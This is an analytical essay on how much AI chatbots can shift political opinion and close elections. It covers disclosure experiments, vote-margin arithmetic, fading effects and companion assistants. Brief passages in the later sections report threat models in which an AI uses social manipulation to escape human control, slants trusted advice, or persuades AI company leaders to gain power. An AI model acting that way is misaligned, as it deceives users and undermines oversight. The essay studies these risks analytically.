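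The experiments on disclosure partly support Mercier, because people became more careful when they learned about a speaker's motives. The correlation of 0.05 isn't a decisive objection, since he accepts that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner and expects them to rely on prior knowledge and the speaker's record instead. Participants in a chat about an unfamiliar policy had little of either. AI changed Americans' opinions of Trump much less, and they already knew a lot about him.

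The control group in the British disclosure experiment is harder to reconcile with his view. Its members knew that the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy, and nearly all realised that it was an AI, yet they moved by 12.6 points. Facts from a biased source can still be worth knowing, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were gullible. But if people can't tell true claims from false ones, they will probably accept some of each.

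Mercier's checks may also be weakest in politics. Someone who buys a bad car soon finds out and blames the seller, but a voter who believes a false statistic about immigration may never discover the mistake and learn from it. She also has little reason to check the claim, since her single vote will almost certainly not change her own life. So even if people are good at learning whom to trust in everyday life, they could be slow to learn whether to trust political AI.

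### The cost of distrusting everything

Distrust also makes people resist true messages. In the experiment on political bias, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among academic economists and was instructed not to make up evidence. Without a warning, 34% of people fully abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those given the stronger claim of bias. That claim also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

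A warning that weakens every message equally doesn't make people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose an AI makes 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and a listener believes half of each, or 40 true claims and 10 false ones. If a warning halves both numbers, she believes 20 true claims and 5 false ones. She avoids 5 false beliefs but misses 20 true ones, and the share of the claims she believes that are true stays at 80%.

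Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. But they tested it on contested political questions, so they can't tell whether it would also make people resist accurate corrections. They argue that future warnings should make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

### Testing repeated contact

Researchers could test whether people learn to resist persuasion by randomly assigning some to talk regularly with a persuasive AI for several months and others to talk with a neutral one. Everyone would then discuss the same new subject with the persuasive AI. If opinions moved less in the first group, its members would have learned some resistance. Judging by the variation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results, about 670 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

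The final conversation should include both true and false claims, to show whether experience makes people more discerning or only more distrustful. Researchers could also tell half the experienced group which earlier claims were false, since people may not learn without that feedback. They should pay participants for answering the surveys but not for talking to the AI. Some participants would then stop replying, and the results should include them, because avoiding the AI may be the main thing people learn.

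## How much is a shift of less than one percentage point worth?

In an evenly matched election, a campaign that persuades one voter in 400 to switch from its opponent raises its chance of victory by about 5 percentage points. In a safe seat, the same shift barely changes that chance. A campaign with tiny effects can therefore sometimes decide who governs, even though nearly every voter's opinion stays the same.

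### How close elections get

American presidential candidates compete for electoral votes, and in most states the winner takes all of them. In 2000, Florida's 25 electoral votes made George W. Bush president by 271 to 266, according to Electoral Vote Map's *2000 Electoral Map*. The Federal Election Commission's official count, *2000 Presidential General Election Results*, gives Bush 2,912,790 votes in Florida and Al Gore 2,912,253. If 269 Bush voters there had chosen Gore instead, Gore would have become president. Gore's 366-vote margin in New Mexico didn't affect the outcome, because Bush won without the state.

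Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if she had carried Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan. She lost them by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 points, according to vote shares on Akashic, a website that republishes election returns. In Michigan the gap was 10,704 votes out of 4.8 million, according to 270toWin's *Trump Wins Michigan* (2016). She would have won all three states if about 0.4% of voters in each had switched from Trump to her.

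Joe Biden led by more than seven million votes nationally in 2020, but he won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each, according to Electoral Vote Map's *2020 Election Results*. Without those states, he would have tied with Donald Trump at 269 electoral votes. His margin in Wisconsin was 20,682 votes, according to Akashic. In 2024, Kamala Harris needed the same three states that Clinton had needed. Of the three, she lost Pennsylvania by the most votes, 120,266, based on the certified totals in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Governor Shapiro Certifies 2024 Presidential Election Results* (2024).

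Referendums can be just as close. In 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 54,288 votes out of about 4.7 million.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress comfortably in November 2026, but some races were extremely close. In Minnesota's 1st congressional district, the Democrat Jake Johnson beat the Republican incumbent by 317 votes after a hand recount of more than 325,000 ballots, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. National Law Review's *Recounts, Concessions, and a Different Delegation* reports that Democrats led by 331 votes in North Carolina's 5th district before a recount, and by 258 in the 3rd, where the Republican conceded. Higham (2026), in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*, reported that the Democrat Scott Colom led Mississippi's Senate race by 5,611 votes on 12 November.

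The last column shows how many of the winner's voters would have had to switch sides to reverse each result:

| Contest | Margin (votes) | Margin (points) | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 0.01 | 269 |
| Michigan, president, 2016 | 10,704 | 0.2 | 5,353 |
| Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 20,682 | 0.6 | 10,342 |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2024 | 120,266 | 1.7 | 60,134 |
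| Quebec, independence referendum, 1995 | 54,288 | 1.2 | 27,145 |
| Mississippi, US Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.6 | 2,806 |
| North Carolina 5th, US House, 2026 | 331 | 0.1 | 166 |
| Minnesota 1st, US House, 2026 | 317 | 0.1 | 159 |

### From a small shift to a chance of winning

If 0.25% of voters change sides, a tied race becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, a margin of half a point. A campaign doesn't know the final margin in advance, so the value of such a small shift depends on how likely the race is to end up that close.

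Suppose that forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 4 points, so that about two-thirds of results fall within 4 points of the forecast margin. The chance of winning is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m + 2s}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the forecast margin, $s$ is the share of voters the campaign wins over from its opponent, $\sigma$ is the standard error, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a tied race, $\Phi(0.5/4) = \Phi(0.125)$, or about 55%. The gain shrinks quickly as the race becomes less even:

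| Forecast | Chance without the shift | Chance with it | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 4 points behind | 15.9% | 19.1% | 3.2 |
| 8 points behind | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.8 |
| 12 points behind | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.07 |

The forecasts' standard error of 4 points is an assumption. If it were 8 points, the gain in a tied race would be only 2.5 percentage points.

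Whether half a point of margin is worth buying depends on the size of the electorate. Hewitt and colleagues assume that each vote costs $200 in television advertising. At that price, half a point would cost about $325,000 in a district the size of Minnesota's 1st and $7 million in Pennsylvania. A party would pay about 20 times as much in Pennsylvania for the same 5-point gain in its chances of winning, though winning there might bring it the presidency.

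### What ordinary campaign contact could achieve

Kalla and Broockman estimated that late contact adds 0.13 points of vote share among the people it reaches, and at most about 0.55. They found effects near zero in both competitive and uncompetitive races, so it is reasonable to apply these figures to a tied one. The table shows the gain in the chance of winning, with the same standard error of 4 points:

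| Share of voters reached | Gain at 0.13 (percentage points) | Gain at 0.55 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 10.8 |

The first row is the most realistic for canvassing, since only about a quarter of voters recalled being canvassed in 2016. The estimate's interval extends below zero, so contacting a quarter of voters could also lower the chance of winning by up to 1.4 points. An advantage of 22 television advertisements per adult would produce the 5-point gain in the original example.

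The best estimate implies that Gore needed one more effective round of contact with about 207,000 Floridians (3.5% of those who voted) to win the state. In North Carolina's 5th district, the losing side would have had to reach about 128,000 of 287,000 voters. In Mississippi, reaching every voter once wouldn't have been enough under the best estimate, but reaching about half of them would have been if the true effect was 0.55 points. Even a 0.55-point effect on every voter would not have won Pennsylvania for Harris.

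The AI text messages of 2026 look even weaker. If their effect matched the middle estimate for Vector's campaigns, a text to each of the 325,000 voters in Minnesota's 1st district would have changed about 19 votes, and the Republican needed 159.

Calculations like these don't show that a campaign was good at persuasion, only that it may have made the difference in a close race. When 537 votes decide a presidency, a confusing ballot paper or a rainy afternoon could have made the difference too.

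### Spotting a close race in advance

Kalla and Broockman counted a race as competitive if a reasonable outside observer would have expected the outcome to be uncertain. Some of the closest races of 2026 would not have met that standard for most of the campaign. Trump had carried Mississippi by nearly 23 points in 2024, and Democrats put money into Scott Colom's Senate campaign there late, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026). Few people had expected a contest there, according to CBS News' *These House and Senate midterm races don't have winners yet* (2026). In Minnesota's 1st district, the incumbent had won by 17 points in 2024, according to FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* (2026).

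Forecasts made a year ahead are also less accurate. If the standard error were 10 points instead of 4, moving 0.25% of voters would add only 2 percentage points to the chance of winning a race that looked tied. In a race the party was expected to lose by 17 points, it would add about half a percentage point. A campaign that starts early would therefore have to spread its effort over many districts, most of which won't end up close.

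Early persuasion tends to fade, but a campaign that waits until the polls narrow will contact voters when they are hardest to persuade.

### Rivals and turnout

Both sides usually know when a race looks close. PBS NewsHour's *Live Results* (2024) reports that Trump and Harris each visited Pennsylvania more often than any other state. Close races also tend to attract money. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* lists five House races decided by 1.7 to 2 points, and the candidates raised between $4 million and $22 million per race. In two of the five, the winner had raised less than the main opponent.

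Only the difference between the two campaigns' effects changes the result. If one side wins over 0.25% of voters and the other wins over 0.15%, the first has a net gain of 0.1%. In a tied race, that raises its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, instead of the 5 it would gain if the other side won over no one. A persuasive AI would therefore help a campaign most if its rivals had nothing similar.

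A campaign might also gain more by getting its own supporters to vote. Kalla and Broockman say their evidence doesn't show how to divide a budget between persuasion and turnout, but their figures allow a rough comparison. By their best estimate for late personal contact, 1,000 conversations win over about six people and add 12 votes to the margin. Working America's visits in North Carolina raised turnout by nearly 2 points, so 1,000 conversations with reliable supporters might add about 20 votes. The equivalent figure from the New Haven trial was 86 votes.

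Turnout therefore looks like the better investment, though this is uncertain. The interval for personal contact runs from a loss of 10 votes per 1,000 conversations to a gain of 33. Some people whom a campaign brings to the polls will also vote for the other side, and a party eventually runs out of supporters who might stay at home. Kalla and Broockman suggest that the difficulty of persuasion may help explain why campaigns increasingly concentrate on mobilizing their existing supporters.

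### What a narrow win brings

A candidate who wins an office by 317 votes gets the same powers as one who wins it by 100,000, but those powers are limited to that office and last one term. A member of the US House, for example, has one vote in 435 for two years. The closest races are often for the least powerful offices. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) describes four winners in New Hampshire's state house, which has 400 members.

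A small lead usually survives a recount, but it isn't completely secure. AP counts about 40 recounts in statewide American elections since 2000, of which only three changed the winner. In 1974, a New Hampshire Senate race ended with the Republican two votes ahead, and the Senate spent weeks examining ballots before the state held a new election. The Democrat won the new election by 27,000 votes, according to Higham.

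A single seat can matter much more when it decides who controls a legislature, because the majority chooses which bills come to a vote. Republicans won the US House by 220 seats to 215 in 2024, so different results in three districts would have given Democrats control. A party doesn't need to know which districts will be decisive if it can gain a little everywhere. The contest for a chamber that looks tied is then roughly like a single tied race. If national forecasts have the same 4-point standard error, a 0.25% shift would again raise the chance of a majority by about 5 percentage points.

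But in many years control isn't close. Democrats won the national House vote by 14 points in 2026, and The Rio Times' *Recounts Loom in Three Tight US House Races* (2026) notes that none of the recounts could have cost them the chamber. A half-point shift in the margin towards Republicans everywhere would have reversed at least three House results, in Minnesota's 1st district and North Carolina's 3rd and 5th, but still left Democrats with a large majority. It would have fallen just short of reversing the Mississippi Senate result.

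Counting only one term also understates the effect of winning some offices. A president appoints federal judges who serve for life, so a few hundred votes in Florida affected American courts long after Bush left the White House.

### Winning an election without moving the public

A campaign's ability to win close elections is not evidence that it can change what a whole public thinks. If 269 Bush voters in Florida had switched to Gore in 2000, the United States would have had a different president but almost the same public opinion. Bush took office despite losing the national popular vote by more than 500,000 votes.

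Winning majority support for a policy that 60% of people oppose would require changing the minds of more than 10% of the public. That is over 40 times the shift in the tied-race example, and choosing the right district wouldn't make it smaller. A politician who wins narrowly might later change that many minds, because partisans often adopt their leaders' positions. But that influence would come from being a party leader, not from the messages that won the election.

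## Can past failures to persuade tell us what AI could do?

Past failures are a good guide to what AI would achieve if it contacted strangers briefly while both sides were campaigning, as campaigns already do. But we can infer little from them about what an AI could do if people consulted it every day for years, because no campaign has had that kind of relationship with millions of voters.

### From small effects to a hard ceiling

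Field experiments show that an extra visit, call or leaflet late in an American general election changes very few votes. This implies a hard ceiling on persuasion only if campaigns' messages were about as good as messages get, voters had enough contact with them, and whatever made voters resist a campaign would also make them resist an AI.

A run of failures is good evidence only about similar attempts. If a researcher tests 49 randomly chosen leaflets and none has a large effect, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of such leaflets would have one. But she has learned very little about whether a month of conversations would have a large effect.

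The failures are also weak evidence of a ceiling if ordinary messages would probably have failed anyway. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a hard ceiling and a message limit are equally likely. She expects campaigns to have tiny effects with 95% probability if there is a ceiling, and with 80% probability if their messages are the problem. After seeing the tiny effects, she should believe in the ceiling with probability

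$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 54\%$$

If she thought campaigns would probably have found any much better message that existed, she might replace the 80% with 40%, and the answer would rise to 70%. So the strength of the inference depends on how well campaigns have searched. Political professionals are bad at predicting which messages work, and most campaign advertisements resemble one another, which suggests that campaigns have searched poorly. But Kalla and Broockman tried hundreds of messages about Trump and Biden in 2020, and the attacks on Trump had little effect.

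### What the AI experiments change

The AI experiments weaken the assumption about messages most clearly on policy issues. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and expert humans, among people who had opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI's lead was also larger among people who had agreed less at the start, although people who already agree have less room to move. It was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

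But the AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information in the same time. This is good evidence that people hadn't heard everything that could change their minds, but weaker evidence that anyone can write far better arguments.

The effect on votes was smaller, with a chatbot moving Americans' choice for president by only one or two points. Perhaps persuasion can't move votes by more than a few points when people already know the candidates very well, or perhaps the chatbots of 2024 weren't persuasive enough to do more. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

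The AI experiments barely test the assumption about contact. A 14-minute conversation is longer than most doorstep visits, but it is still a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The American participants were in the middle of a presidential campaign, so the chatbot only added to what they had already heard, like the extra leaflet in a field experiment. Neither kind of study shows what would happen if one side used AI throughout a campaign and the other didn't.

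People would resist an AI for some of the same reasons they resist campaigns, because party labels and existing knowledge are obstacles to any persuader. But they may distrust an AI they have chosen to consult less than they distrust a campaign.

### Why some people expect more from AI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation among six "superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted. An AI that was good at AI research might also be able to improve its own social skills, in which case a weak persuader today could become a strong one without any human working on it.

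Bostrom defined these powers relative to other agents, so an AI could have the social one and still persuade only one voter in 100, if that is the most anyone can persuade. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, also used a relative standard when he wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. AI has arguably met that standard in text conversations about policy, since it beat champion debaters. But its effect was small ten months later, so we can infer little about how much influence an AI would have from the fact that it is "superhuman" at persuasion.

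In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI persuasion to improve gradually, along with defences against it, and thought society would become somewhat worse at reasoning together. His argument didn't rely on AI becoming overwhelmingly persuasive. He worried most that ideological groups would use AI to recruit people and to make existing members harder to win over. Groups with more money and data would build better tools, which might leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies.

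The record of failed persuasion is a weak objection to the idea that AI could strengthen the loyalty of existing members. The trials mostly measured whether campaigns could win people over. In Erie County in 1940, the campaign mainly gave people reasons to keep the choice they had already made, which seems to be what political communication does best.

Kokotajlo also argued that small advantages matter if ideas spread from person to person. If people pass on one side's message 10% more often at each step, it reaches about 2.6 times as many people after ten steps. The evidence on whether political persuasion spreads like this is mixed. The effects of the Facebook advertisements in Mexico may have spread in a similar way, but the Beijing students who read uncensored news passed on little of what they learned.

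In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) considered the poor record of canvassing and agreed that nobody had found a scalable way to change people's politics in short interactions. She also thought evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. But friends and partners probably have much more influence than campaigns, and an AI could give every voter as much personal attention as they do, which campaigns can't.

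Barnes described two ways this might work. A companion AI might become about as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner. An assistant might earn people's trust by being right about things they could check, then influence them on things they couldn't. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make and carry out long-term strategic plans. She gave only 15% to a stronger persuader, which would have an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source after talking to them for as long as they liked. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up".

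Her argument explains well why brief contact might fail when a long relationship would succeed. But she also noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Americans had friends, partners and years of news coverage during that time, so even constant influence doesn't necessarily change people's party. However, the figure doesn't show that they would have resisted someone who was trying to change their minds, because many people choose partners and friends who already agree with them.

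### Why others doubt it

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They point out that the large effects some had predicted for 2024 didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They attribute this partly to how people consume information and decide whom to trust. They were already sceptical in 2023, which makes their account more convincing than one devised after the elections.

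A calm election year like 2024 can rule out only large effects. Without a control group, nobody would notice if AI had moved a national result by half a point, which would be enough to decide a close election. AI has also changed since then. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that 2024 brought no widespread catastrophe but warn against mistaking this for stability.

Researchers who study online misinformation stress how little attention any one source gets. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian propaganda on Facebook before the 2016 election as its main example. The propaganda may have reached 126 million Americans, but it made up only about one in 25,000 items (0.004%) that Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. Budak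 and colleagues add that even a fleeting effect may require sustained repetition, and that people can avoid the news altogether.

This is a strong argument against expecting much from AI that posts messages or texts strangers. It applies less to assistants, because people seek them out. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions use them to find or create information about elections. If assistants replaced much of what people now read and watch, they could reach people repeatedly, which Russian propaganda failed to do.

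In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the narrower prediction that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually have little or nothing to lose. The later experiment in which AI outdid professional fundraisers doesn't refute their prediction, since people gave at most £1 to a charity many would support anyway. But a voter also has almost nothing to lose by choosing a different candidate, so their argument is stronger for scams or dangerous acts than for elections.

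The two camps now agree on more than readers would guess from their headlines. Hackenburg and colleagues have some of the best evidence that AI is persuasive, yet they write that limited attention and existing attitudes have long restricted lasting changes of opinion, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. The two camps still disagree mainly about what happens when people talk to a persuasive AI many times, which the experiments haven't tested.

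### What a lead in AI would add

The most obvious advantage would be exclusive access to the best persuader. It could give a lead of several points on a policy issue over a rival that relied on human experts, but most of that lead would fade within months. The lead over a rival with a slightly older AI would probably be smaller. Training a model to persuade seems to help more than making it larger, so a company with the best general model could lose to one that had trained a weaker model specifically for persuasion.

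That training needs data on which conversations persuade people. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the contests between AI and human experts, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations at $20 an hour, about 1,600 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues analysed. But most of the effect they measured disappeared within months, so a model trained on people's immediate answers might mainly learn to produce temporary changes. A company whose users came back for years could train its model on lasting changes instead.

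A popular assistant could also give its owner influence without any campaign. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, unlike with a salesman, it would usually be in people's interest to trust what a very capable AI told them, so they might not notice when one piece of advice was slanted. Such influence would avoid much of the suspicion that campaigns face.

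In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman said that users consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a big technology company. He also described a future assistant that "gets to know you over your life". According to the episode's summary, he worries more about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover. He thought taking money to recommend a worse hotel would probably be catastrophic for users' trust. Secretly favouring a candidate could do similar damage if people found out, which gives companies a reason not to do it. That deterrent is weaker if the slant consists of choosing which true facts to mention.

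Some people spend a lot of time talking to companion chatbots. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, report that users of Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot originally made by Microsoft, averaged 23 exchanges per session. People texting each other averaged nine, according to the company's own study. Burtell and Woodside imagine a companion asking what someone thought of a political debate, then casting doubt on one of the candidates. The companion wouldn't need to get voters to reply, because they would already be talking to it.

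Long relationships could also overcome fading. Barnes argued that an AI doesn't need to persuade someone permanently if the person comes back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation moves a voter's preference by $x$ points, and a share $\rho$ of the accumulated effect is left by the next one. If every conversation adds the same amount, the effect eventually levels off at

$$E = \frac{x}{1 - \rho}$$

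The earlier figures for Trump and Harris were 1.4 points per conversation, with a third of that left after a month. If every conversation added the same amount, the total effect would level off at 2.1 points with one conversation a month, 6.2 with one a week and 39 with one a day. The last figure is hard to believe for such familiar candidates, so later conversations presumably add less. If each added half as much as the one before, the total could never exceed 2.8 points, even if none of the effect faded.

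Past campaigns do little to help us choose between these cases. Acronym's advertisements appeared hundreds of times per person and barely affected turnout, so repetition alone isn't enough. But the campaign didn't test repeated conversations, in which a persuader can remember what someone said last week and come back with a new argument.

An AI might also gain power by persuading a few important people instead of the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be obvious targets, partly because they already expect good things from AI. The suggestion is speculative, and we can't tell from trials on ordinary voters whether this would work.

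### When both sides have the same AI

Two equally persuasive AIs might cancel each other out if every voter heard from both, as equally strong arguments did in Chong and Druckman's framing experiments. None of the AI experiments described here had rival chatbots try to persuade the same person about the same question.

In practice, most people would probably use one assistant much more than any other. Suppose 40% of voters use an assistant that favours one candidate, 10% use one that favours the opponent, and each assistant moves its users' votes by 2 points. The first candidate gains

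$$(0.4 - 0.1) \times 2 = 0.6$$

points, although the AIs are equally good. To offset a rival, a party needs a similar audience as well as a similar model.

Equal access could also give AI suppliers more power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same companies, those companies could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Models that anyone can download make this more likely, because their original developers can't easily control how people use them.

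A technical lead may not last long. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate was for general capability, so the lag in persuasion could be longer or shorter. A three-month lead could be enough to affect one election, particularly since persuasion close to the vote has less time to fade. It would be much less useful for changing public opinion over several years, because rivals would have similar models for most of that time. A popular assistant's advantage could last longer, since rivals might match its model in months but take years to win over its users.
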